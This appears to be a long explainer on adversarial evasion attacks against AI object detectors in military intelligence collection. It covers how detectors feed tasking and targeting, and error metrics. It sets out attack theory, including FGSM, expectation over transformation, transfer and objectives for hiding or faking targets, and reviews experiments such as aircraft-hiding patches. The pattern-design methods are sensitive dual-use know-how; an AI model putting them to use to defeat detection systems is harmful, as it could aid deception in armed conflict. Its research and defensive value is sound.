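# How evasion attacks on AI object detectors create false negatives and false positives in military intelligence collection

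## How image detectors serve military intelligence, and the ways they err

An object detector is a computer-vision model that searches an image for certain classes of object, such as tanks, aircraft or ships. It draws a box around each one it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. Armed forces run detectors over drone video and satellite imagery because their sensors collect far more than their analysts can watch. An evasion attack deliberately changes a trained detector's input to cause a wrong output, without altering the model. For instance, an attacker might lay a printed pattern on the roof of a vehicle. A successful attack can make the detector miss a target, mislabel it, or report one that isn't there. The harm depends on the stage of intelligence work at which the detector is used, and on who looks at an image after the detector has processed it.

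### From one tasking order to the next

Drones and satellites have for some time collected more imagery than people can review. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some US drones recorded round-the-clock footage that nobody reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

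Suppose a headquarters wants to know whether an armoured brigade is still in its garrison. It files a collection request, which competes with other requests for the same satellites. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) does much of the sorting. It tasks imaging satellites and analyses their pictures for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. *National Security Space Programs*, Markham's (2026) testimony to Congress as NGA's deputy director, describes a centre where agency staff and their partners sit side by side to balance the requests and plan the satellites' work, which the agency calls "informed collection orchestration". When the image arrives, NGA runs it through computer-vision models, which produce millions of detections a day, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth's (2025) speech as the agency's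 director.

A detection can then go to several places. NGA says on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its tip-offs and alerts go to systems, collectors and analysts. An analyst using Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, sees the detection as a yellow box on the imagery and confirms or rejects the label. In public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user can then select the detected target, compare the strike assets in the area by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects in the same interface. A detection can also direct a second, usually sharper, sensor to the same place, which collection managers call tip and cue. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, gives the example of an automated engine that kept a container ship under continuous watch after signs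 of suspicious activity.

Detection results help determine which images are collected next. If the detector counted forty tanks in the garrison last week and counts five today, a collection manager will want images of the nearby rail yards and roads, and some other request will wait. This process is getting faster, so a wrong count would also affect collection sooner. Whitworth reported that a simplified interface cut the time to create a collection request from 60 minutes to five in exercises, and NGA plans a service that will continuously offer options to collection managers.

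When a detector finds nothing in an image, it puts no box on the screen and sends no cue. If people look only at what the detector flags, nobody has a reason to open that image, whereas a false positive at least reaches someone who can reject it. A later image or another sensor may still reveal what the detector missed, and analysts who have a baseline for a site can notice a sudden absence. But they may misinterpret it. If the brigade in the example had merely disguised its tanks, analysts could mistake the low count for a departure and direct satellites to search for the tanks elsewhere.

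### Present use, and what people still check

Two American systems named Maven descend from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to cope with drone video. NGA Maven uses computer vision to detect objects in imagery and video. In March 2026, Markham said that it had over 30,000 active users and that military commands credit it with cutting the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir develops, displays detections together with many other feeds. A Pentagon official put its users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps has since opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

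A second official told Harper's conference audience that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Nobody has published how many of those targets were first flagged by a detector, and the platform also carries intelligence reports and maps. The figure is better evidence of how fast people have to check targets than of how well the detectors work.

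NGA also buys detections. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, reported a contract for Maxar to supply detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars within hours of taking the image.

Ukraine runs an automatic detector inside DELTA, its combat information system. The detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a release that the defence publisher Janes dates to 10 August. In 2024 the ministry said in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that the detector helped human operators decide faster and make fewer mistakes from fatigue.

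People still do much of the image analysis. Pierson writes that American analysts still scan imagery, identify objects and assess change by hand, and treat automation as advice. Markham estimated that automated tools do about 30% of basic analytic work at NGA's regional processing hubs. Analysts remain responsible for validating the labels in Maven Smart System. Whitworth reserved positive identification, the formal finding that an object is what it appears to be, for the President, the Secretary of Defense and the commanders to whom they delegate it.

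The checking has gaps, though. NGA uses AI to sift the millions of daily detections, so a person is unlikely to study each one. The agency also circulates some products made without human involvement, labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth defended the practice but allowed that targeting, warning and safety of navigation may need a human to double-check. Human validation also covers only what the detector has reported. Pierson wants the agencies to make machine-first detection the default and require a justification for manual scanning. Her argument from volume is hard to answer, but the change would remove what is probably the best existing chance of catching a target that the detector missed.

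### What a detector puts out

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector's usual output. For each candidate object, the model gives four numbers that set the position and size of a box, and a score for each class it was trained to recognize. Many designs add an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. Some detectors multiply the objectness score by the class score, so a box with an objectness of 0.8 and a tank score of 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.72. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and labels directly from the image. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may hold an object, then refine and classify each region.

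A detector's raw output can include dozens of overlapping boxes for a single truck. The software first discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the best remaining box. The software measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways from the other by half its width, have an IoU of one third. Some newer detectors, such as DETR, predict the final set of boxes directly, without suppression.

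Either step can lose a real object with no attacker involved. Where trucks stand close together, suppression may delete one truck's box as a duplicate of its neighbour's. The threshold discards any detection that scores below it, so if it is set at 0.5, a tank whose score drops from 0.55 to 0.45 disappears from the screen. An attacker who wants to hide that tank only has to cause the same small drop.

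### Counting the errors

A false negative is a real target that the detector misses, and a false positive is a report of a target where there is none. Mislabelling a detected object counts as both, so a tank labelled as a truck is a false negative for tanks and a false positive for trucks. How specific the labels must be depends on the user. Pierson notes that the label "tank" is often enough for an analyst, while someone choosing targets may have to tell a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian models.

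Recall is the share of real targets that the detector reports, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false positives. The table gives invented figures for one detector run at three thresholds on imagery containing 100 tanks.

| Threshold | Tanks reported (true positives) | Tanks missed (false negatives) | False reports (false positives) | Recall | Precision |
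|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92 | 8 | 138 | 92% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 57 | 43 | 3 | 57% | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 recovers 12 tanks but adds 118 false reports. Raising it to 0.75 removes nearly all the false reports but loses 43 of the 100 tanks. A warning centre worried about a surprise attack would lean towards the low setting, and a strike cell towards the high one. Pierson finds little doctrine for handling confidence scores, so whoever configures the software may in practice make the choice.

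Because of this trade-off, an attack that causes one kind of error can also lead to the other. An opponent who lowers the detector's scores for real tanks causes false negatives at first. If the operators respond by lowering the threshold, they detect some of those tanks again but also get more false positives. An opponent who plants false targets may tempt the operators to raise the threshold, which would make the detector miss real targets.

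Precision depends on the scene as well as the model. If the same detector is run at 0.50 over equally cluttered imagery with 10 tanks instead of 100, it will find about 8 of them and still make about 20 false reports, so its precision falls from 80% to about 29%. Wide-area searches are closer to this second case because targets are rare.

Public claims about fielded systems seldom give both precision and recall. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that its detector finds 70% of all enemy targets in the video it analyses. This is a self-reported recall figure. The ministry gives no precision figure and does not explain how it counted the targets that the system missed.

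Researchers usually combine the two ratios into mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. For each class, they gradually lower the threshold, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. A detection counts as correct only if its IoU with the true box reaches a set value, often 0.5. They then average the areas over the classes and, in many benchmarks, over several IoU values. The score is useful for comparing models, but an armed force runs its detector at one threshold, and a fall in mAP does not show which kind of error caused it. Even in large numbers, false boxes that score lower than every true detection leave the area under the curve unchanged, although an analyst working at a low threshold would have to look at all of them.

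### Camouflage, decoys, unfamiliar images and computed patterns

A wrong result on the screen does not reveal its cause, and discussions of evasion often mix up four of them.

Ordinary camouflage, such as a net, foliage or paint that matches the ground, makes a target harder to tell apart from its surroundings. It works on both human eyes and models, and people can use it without knowing anything about the model. A physical decoy, such as an inflatable tank, imitates the shape and colour of a target. If a detector reports the decoy as a target, that is a false positive, but an analyst who looks at the same image may well make the same mistake.

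A detector may fail on inputs unlike its training images, such as tanks in snow if all the training tanks stood on sand. This out-of-distribution failure requires no intent to deceive. Pierson warns that models trained on static datasets can quickly go out of date as adversaries modify their equipment. A crew that welds a cage over its turret to stop drones could defeat a detector by accident.

To make a computed pattern, a designer has a computer repeatedly adjust the colours of a vehicle's patch or paint scheme until a particular model's output is wrong. The result can be so garish that a person would spot the vehicle at once, and it may not work against a different model. Most research on evasion attacks concerns these patterns, although a net or decoy deployed to fool a detector serves the same purpose.

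When a detector misses a vehicle carrying a pattern computed to fool it, the cause may be the pattern's specific design or simply that the vehicle looks unlike anything in the training images. These two causes are the hardest to tell apart. An experimenter can separate them by putting an arbitrary pattern of the same size and similar colours on the same vehicle. If the detector misses the vehicle just as often, computing the pattern did not make it more effective.

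In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, examined attacks designed to hide objects. They judged many of these attacks infeasible in operations because the attacker must know a great deal about the model and often has no practical way to deliver the attack. They found that older methods of concealment can be cheaper, more practical and often more effective. Their study concerns false negatives, so it leaves open how attacks that create false targets compare with plain decoys in cost and effectiveness.

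### What the attacker can reach, and what the attacker knows

A digital attack changes the pixels of an image after the sensor has captured it, while a physical attack changes the scene that the sensor photographs. Physical attacks require less access, because an opponent attacking digitally would need to get inside the intelligence agency's own data chain, between the satellite and the detector. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO-affiliated centre, points out that armed forces most want AI in enemy-held areas, where the enemy has the most control over the environment.

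The pattern then has to work despite printing, distance, changing light and an unknown camera angle. Designers try to allow for this by simulating these conditions as they compute the pattern and by favouring colours that a printer can reproduce. Nguyen and colleagues call real-world evaluation exceptionally costly, which helps explain why so much of the published evidence comes from digital tests.

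Either kind of attack can target different parts of the detector's output. Attackers can lower objectness scores so that the detector misses real objects, raise them so that it draws boxes on empty ground, or push the class scores towards a wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues also describe attacks that create so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression slows down, delaying the whole system.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have the model itself, including its internal weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, they have no access to the internals, and grey-box attacks fall in between. Some black-box attackers can still send images to the target model and read the boxes it returns, but an opponent of NGA would not normally be able to do even that. Such an opponent would have to compute the pattern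 on a surrogate, a model they do possess, and hope the pattern also works on the model in the field, which is called transfer. Nguyen and colleagues rate black-box attacks as the hardest to carry out effectively. White-box results therefore describe the danger to a model whose weights an opponent has obtained, and overstate the danger to one that has stayed secret. Zhang and colleagues advise the US Defense Department to work out how much leaked knowledge of its models would help an attacker.

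## Theory: why small changes can fool an image model

Researchers first found these weaknesses in image classifiers, which are simpler than detectors because they give one label to a whole image and draw no boxes. Most of the theory also comes from work on classifiers, and it needs some additions before it applies to a detector that searches a wide scene.

### Early attacks on classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. They took images that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had labelled correctly, and altered the pixels so slightly that a person could hardly see a difference. AlexNet labelled the altered images "ostrich". Random changes are far less harmful. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of the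 digits right when random noise made them barely readable to people. Changes computed to fool it, about a sixteenth as strong as the noise, reduced its accuracy to zero.

In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a computed change to a photograph of a panda, and a network called GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. The change, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved each pixel value by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

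Later groups stopped trying to make the changes invisible and worked with real objects. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was a swirl of computed colours, and it worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. It also didn't depend on the scene, so one person could design it and others could print it.

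In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car. They cropped each frame to the sign by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether a system would find the sign.

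In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a toy turtle with a colour pattern on its shell and body, computed to make an image classifier label it a rifle. They had picked "rifle" at random as the wrong label. Out of 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong object, and 2 as a turtle. It correctly labelled the same turtle in its normal colours.

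### How tiny shifts add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that became one of the most widely held. Take the simplest possible model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker can shift each input by at most a small amount ε. The score changes most if the attacker shifts every input by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that all the shifts push the score in the same direction. The score then moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε.

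A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Suppose a linear model takes inputs from 0 to 1, each weight has a size of 0.01, and an attacker shifts every input by 1/255, which is one brightness step. If every shift pushes the score in the direction the attacker wants, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015.

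Many models use the logistic function to turn a score into a probability, so a score of 3 becomes about 95%. An attacker who lowers that score by 5.9 cuts the correct label's probability to about 5%, while the random shifts would only lower it from 95.3% to 95.2%. Shifts with random signs would have to be about 388 brightness steps per input to do the same damage, but an 8-bit image only has 255. A detector that works well despite sensor noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

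A deep network isn't a simple weighted sum, but an attacker with a copy of it can treat it as one in the neighbourhood of a given image. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this with one formula:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. J measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the error changes as each pixel value increases. The method keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, multiplies it by ε, and adds the resulting pattern η to the image.

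The team tried the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The shifts in these tests were a quarter of the full brightness range. They were easy to see, but people could still read the digits.

The same arithmetic may explain why patterns for vehicles tend to be garish. An attacker on the ground controls only the pixels that show the vehicle. If its roof fills 20 by 10 pixels, the attacker controls 600 inputs, three per pixel. With the weights from the example, shifting each input by one brightness step would move the score by only 0.02, while shifting each by half the brightness range would move it by 3. The linear estimate is unreliable for such large shifts, so these figures show only the general effect of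 controlling few pixels.

### Rival explanations

Szegedy and colleagues suggested the harmful images lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever find. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image progressively further in one harmful direction and recording the label at each step. The model kept giving wrong labels over long stretches, so the harmful images seemed to fill broad regions.

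Later work has refuted the strict version of the linear account, in which a network responds linearly all the way from an image to its attacked version. Networks of the usual kind respond linearly only within small regions of input, and their behaviour changes at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version lie in different regions, and that the response bends more in the attack direction than in random directions. The method can still work, because a change in roughly the right direction raises the error even if the response along the way is uneven.

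The linear account also does little to explain why a network should rely on faint patterns that people don't notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these patterns are real clues. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image x. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes each image, within a set limit, to make the feature as misleading as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For tanks, the outline of a turret might be a robust feature and a faint paint texture a non-robust one. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so it encourages a network to use both kinds.

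To test the idea, the team built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. They altered each one slightly so that an existing model gave it a wrong label, then used that label in the training set. A picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

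If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the old model, the new one should have got no more than the 10% expected from guessing. It got 63.3% right when the team chose the wrong labels at random. It still got 43.7% right when they gave all images in a class the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The faint alterations evidently carried information that helps to recognise real objects.

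This doesn't prove that every successful attack uses such clues, and Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how real the clues are, arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, models should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

Crawford and colleagues take a middle position, separating attacks that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular trained network. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points. They counted an altered image as a bug if it hardly changed the copies' output. About 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary model fell into or near this category with shifts of at most 3 brightness steps, but only 0.2% did with shifts of up to 8 steps.

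Bugs are also fragile. The team applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to the attacked images. Images from ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while images designed to fool only one network returned to their correct label 86% of the time. A vehicle's appearance changes in similar ways when a drone moves or a cloud passes, so a painted pattern that relied on bugs would probably fail in the field. But the experiments used tiny images and altered the whole picture, and nobody has yet tested which printed patches on vehicles rely on bugs.

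Newer research examines how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then partly activates others, and an attacker can exploit this interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference in ordinary models as in models that resist attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, but that models can also be vulnerable without it.

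These explanations are partly compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the last two by arguing that a model trained to resist attacks drops its non-robust features and so has fewer features to pack together. The paper also describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. None of the theories can predict how often a given pattern will hide a given vehicle, so that evidence has to come from experiments.

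### Patterns that survive a change of angle and light

Faint pixel changes often stop working when someone prints the image and photographs it from a new angle. The turtle kept working because Athalye and colleagues had built the changes of view into the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the pattern that works best on average over a range of conditions. The attacker chooses the altered object x′ to maximise

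Eₜ[log P(target label | t(x′))] − λ · Eₜ[d(t(x′), t(x))]

In this formula, t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change in brightness or added camera noise, and Eₜ is the average over many such transformations. P is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. The second part penalises the visible difference d between the altered object and the original x, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. An attacker who doesn't mind a conspicuous pattern can leave the penalty out.

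The computer improves the pattern in many small steps. At each step it applies several random transformations to the current pattern and calculates which colour changes would help in each case. It then makes the changes that help on average. Averaging tends to cancel out details that work from only one viewpoint, so the pattern accumulates details that work from most viewpoints.

For the turtle, the transformations included moving a simulated camera around a 3D model and errors in the printer's colours. Athalye and colleagues had already tested 200 computed colour patterns in simulation, where the model gave the chosen wrong label in 83.4% of views on average. The rate for the printed turtle was similar, at 82%. A printed baseball designed to pass for an espresso was given that label in only 59 of 100 photographs.

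Eykholt and colleagues thought simulated transformations might miss some physical effects, so they also used photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles. Brown and colleagues averaged over background scenes as well as the sticker's size, angle and position, which is why their sticker worked in scenes it had not been designed for.

The method prepares a pattern only for the conditions its designer included. A pattern designed for a drone at 100 metres may not work against a satellite. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change, and the range can be so wide that no pattern works across all of it. An attacker who doesn't know which sensor will pass overhead, or when, has to choose between a pattern tuned to a few likely views and a weaker or more conspicuous one that covers more.

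### Why an attack on one model can fool another

Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks can transfer between models, but unevenly. They altered images of digits until one small network misclassified all of them, then tested other models on the same images. A similar but smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them, and a network of a different design misclassified only 2.7%.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights partly lines up with another's. In the example with 150,528 inputs, a second model might have weights of the same size whose signs match the first model's on 60% of the inputs. On that model, 60% of the shifts push the score the way the attacker wants and 40% push it back, so the score moves a fifth as far as on the first model, about 1.2 instead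 of 5.9. That is still nearly 80 times the effect of random shifts, and the attacker can make up some of the loss by using larger shifts.

Ilyas and colleagues likewise conclude that models trained on similar data pick up many of the same non-robust clues, so an attack that manipulates those clues works on all of them. They trained five network designs on the set of seemingly mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the original model.

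If this is right, an opponent would do better with a surrogate trained similarly to the target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) supports this, reporting that transfer depends heavily on how the two models are related and is strongly associated with shared pretraining. Pretraining is the early, general stage of a model's training, and many developers download a network that someone else has pretrained. If an armed force builds its detector on a public network, an opponent can download the same network and use it to design patterns. The study tested models that recognise faked media, so the effect on detectors for aerial imagery may be larger or smaller.

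Researchers disagree about whether attacks transfer better when they are computed on a surrogate that resists attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that they do, because models trained on attacked images rely on more general features, which other models share. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models by robustness and found no reliable link between their rank and how well attacks transferred from them. Both results may be true, because the first comes from comparing defended models with ordinary ones and the second from comparing defended models with each other.

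An attacker can also compute one pattern against several surrogates, so that it exploits weaknesses they share. Brown and colleagues used four classifiers to design a patch that would make a model label an image as a toaster, then tested it on a fifth. The patch worked, but it had to cover more of the image than one designed for a known model. A printed version also had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

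### From one label to many boxes

Detectors at first seemed to resist these tricks. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered stop signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method worked on the YOLO detector.

Several things make a detector harder to fool than a classifier. In the stop-sign experiment, the classifier received images cropped so that the sign filled the picture. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the frames more randomly, the share labelled "Speed Limit 45" fell to 70% on average. A detector gets no such crop and examines many overlapping candidate boxes of different sizes, so a pattern that disrupts detection in one box may not disrupt it in neighbouring boxes.

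A classifier also has to choose a single label for the whole picture. Brown and colleagues think their toaster patch worked because it was more conspicuous to the model than anything else in view. A detector can report both the banana and the toaster, so they expected such a patch to make a detector report a toaster where the patch lay, without affecting the rest of the scene. On this reasoning, a patch made for a classifier would tend to create a false target rather than hide a real one. To hide an object, the designer has to optimize the patch against the boxes the detector draws around it.

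The pattern must also be able to influence those boxes. Each part of a detector's output depends on a limited area of the image, known as its receptive field. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN were harder to attack than one-stage detectors. They attribute this partly to smaller receptive fields, which limit how far a local pattern's effect can spread.

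### Hiding, relabelling and creating targets

The attacker's goal can be written as a quantity to maximize or minimize. In a detector that multiplies objectness by class score, candidate box i has confidence pᵢ · sᵢ(c) for class c. The attacker's pattern is denoted δ.

To hide a tank, the attacker wants every box that covers it to fall below the threshold. That means choosing δ to minimise the strongest of them:

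minimise, over δ, the largest pᵢ · sᵢ(tank) among the boxes that cover the tank

Suppression normally keeps the strongest box on an object and discards the weaker ones that overlap it. Suppose three boxes on the tank have confidences of 0.72, 0.66 and 0.61. If the pattern lowers only the first to 0.20, suppression keeps the second instead, and the analyst still sees a tank. Lowering the objectness scores is often the simplest approach, because it weakens each box for all classes at once.

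To relabel the tank as a truck, the attacker leaves the objectness high and swaps the class scores:

maximise, over δ, pᵢ · sᵢ(truck) − pᵢ · sᵢ(tank) for the boxes that cover the tank

The box in the earlier example has an objectness of 0.8 and a tank score of 0.9. If the pattern cuts the tank score to 0.10 and raises the truck score to 0.85, the detector reports a truck with a confidence of 0.68. Nguyen and colleagues describe another way to produce the wrong label, in which the attacker minimises the error measure that developers use to train the detector, but with the wrong label in place of the right one. Because that measure adds up the errors in class, objectness and box position, minimising it also keeps the box in a plausible place.

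To create a tank on empty ground, the attacker raises the confidence of a box there:

maximise, over δ, the largest pᵢ · sᵢ(tank) among the boxes on the empty ground

Creating a false target is easier than hiding a real one in that it takes only one box above the threshold, provided no stronger box overlaps it, whereas hiding a target means pushing every box on it below the threshold. But hiding needs a smaller change in score, because real targets start closer to the threshold than empty ground does. If confidence is a logistic function of an underlying score and the threshold is 0.5, a tank detected at 0.55 confidence disappears when its score falls by just over 0.2, and one at 0.95 when its score falls by 2.9. Empty ground at 0.001 needs a rise of 6.9 to be detected as a target. The easiest attack is therefore to hide a real target that the detector only just recognises, such as a small,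 distant or partly covered vehicle.

Models can be confident about images that resemble nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues gave random noise to a network that had learned to read digits, and it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases. This was partly because the network had to divide its probability among ten digits and could not answer "none". When they let it score each digit separately, as many detectors do with their classes, the rate was still 68%. They could train the network to reject all the random noise, but one gradient step applied to the noise fooled it again. Detectors see a lot of empty background in training, which should reduce accidental false positives, but the experiment suggests that this protects much less against false positives that an attacker computes.

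An attack can also change the position or size of a box. Nguyen and colleagues mention attacks that shrink the boxes around objects. A benchmark may then count a tank as missed because the predicted box overlaps too little with the correct one. An analyst would still see a box on the tank, so the lower benchmark score overstates the practical harm. Shrinking can also stop duplicate boxes from overlapping, so suppression fails to remove them and one tank appears as several.

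For a physical attack, the designer averages one of these objectives over viewpoints, and perhaps over several surrogate models, and restricts the pattern to the surface that can carry it. Designers favour printable colours and, as Nguyen and colleagues describe, may also penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera may not capture them. This constraint is severe in aerial images. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a stripe 5 centimetres wide blends into its surroundings before the detector receives the image.

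## Digital experiments: hiding and mislabelling targets

In most published tests, the experimenter adds the pattern to an image that a sensor has already captured, so printing, camera blur and haze do not degrade it. Such a test usually gives an upper bound on how well the pattern would work outdoors. A pattern that fails on stored images is unlikely to hide a real vehicle, but one that succeeds may still fail at a distance or in bad weather. For example, Zhang and colleagues cut the detection rates of three aerial detectors to nearly zero with digital patches, but printed patches on a real Jeep stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet.

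### How much the attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues also measured how an attack weakens as the attacker knows less about the model. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 until it labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it with 10,000 images it had not been trained on, altered using the fast gradient sign method. In the white-box version, they computed the changes on the classifier itself. In the other four, the attacker had to train a surrogate with whatever information was available.

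| What the attacker has | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself, including its weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network design | 10% |
| The network design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The two best-informed attackers made the classifier no more useful than guessing, which would score 10%. The black-box attacker, who had none of this information, still lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for the white-box attacker. Blurring the images used to train the black-box attacker's surrogate model, to imitate a different sensor, raised accuracy under attack only from 18% to 20%. These figures suggest that secrecy gives little protection, but Zhang and colleagues still advise the US Defense Department to guard its weights and training data.

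The figures may not carry over to military models, because CIFAR-10 is a toy dataset. Its images are 32 pixels square, and each shows a single object that the classifier didn't have to locate. The attacker could also change all 1,024 pixels, whereas an opponent on the ground controls only the vehicle's pixels.

The dataset may also make surrogates look too good. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the images are so alike that the attacker's surrogate closely resembled the target. An opponent would probably find it harder to imitate a military collection of drone or satellite images. It is also unclear how wrong the attacker's guess about the design was, because the main text gives the target 64 hidden layers, while a note describes a three-layer network. The experiment shows that an attack can work without access to the model, but not how often one would work against a military detector.

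### Patches over aircraft

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander et al., 2020) tested patches meant to hide parked aircraft. Most of the researchers worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They saw such patches as an alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to spread over large objects such as planes.

The researchers used satellite and aerial images from the public DOTA collection and a YOLOv2 detector to which they had full access. The computer adjusted the patch to lower the highest objectness score in each image. Since a parked plane can point in any direction, the computer also rotated the patch at random during the calculation, and the finished patterns were mostly circular.

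As a control, the team pasted random colour noise of the same size on the same planes. They scored the results by average precision, the single-class version of mAP. They treated the detector's own detections on unaltered images as the correct answers, so unmarked planes scored 100% by definition.

The large patch was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the box around the plane, so it covered 4% of the box. It reduced average precision to 5.6%, but a patch of random noise the same size reduced it to 52.3%, so about half of the loss came from covering part of the plane. The small patch covered only 1% of the box and reduced average precision to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for noise, so the computed pattern caused nearly all of that loss. With the threshold set so that four out of five reports were correct, the detector found none of the planes carrying the large patch.

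Other versions worked less well. A large patch beside the plane reduced average precision only to 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise in the same place. A small patch in duller colours had much less effect than the colourful one, and splitting the small patch in two did not make it more effective. When the team shrank the large pattern to the size of the small one, average precision was 23.6 points lower than with noise, compared with 56.2 points lower for the pattern computed for that size. An attacker who misjudges the scale of the image could therefore lose more than half of the effect.

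The random noise patches used as a control averaged out to grey, while the most effective computed patches were colourful, so colour alone may explain some of the difference in their effect. The team did not print any patches or test them on another detector.

### A faint pattern over the whole image

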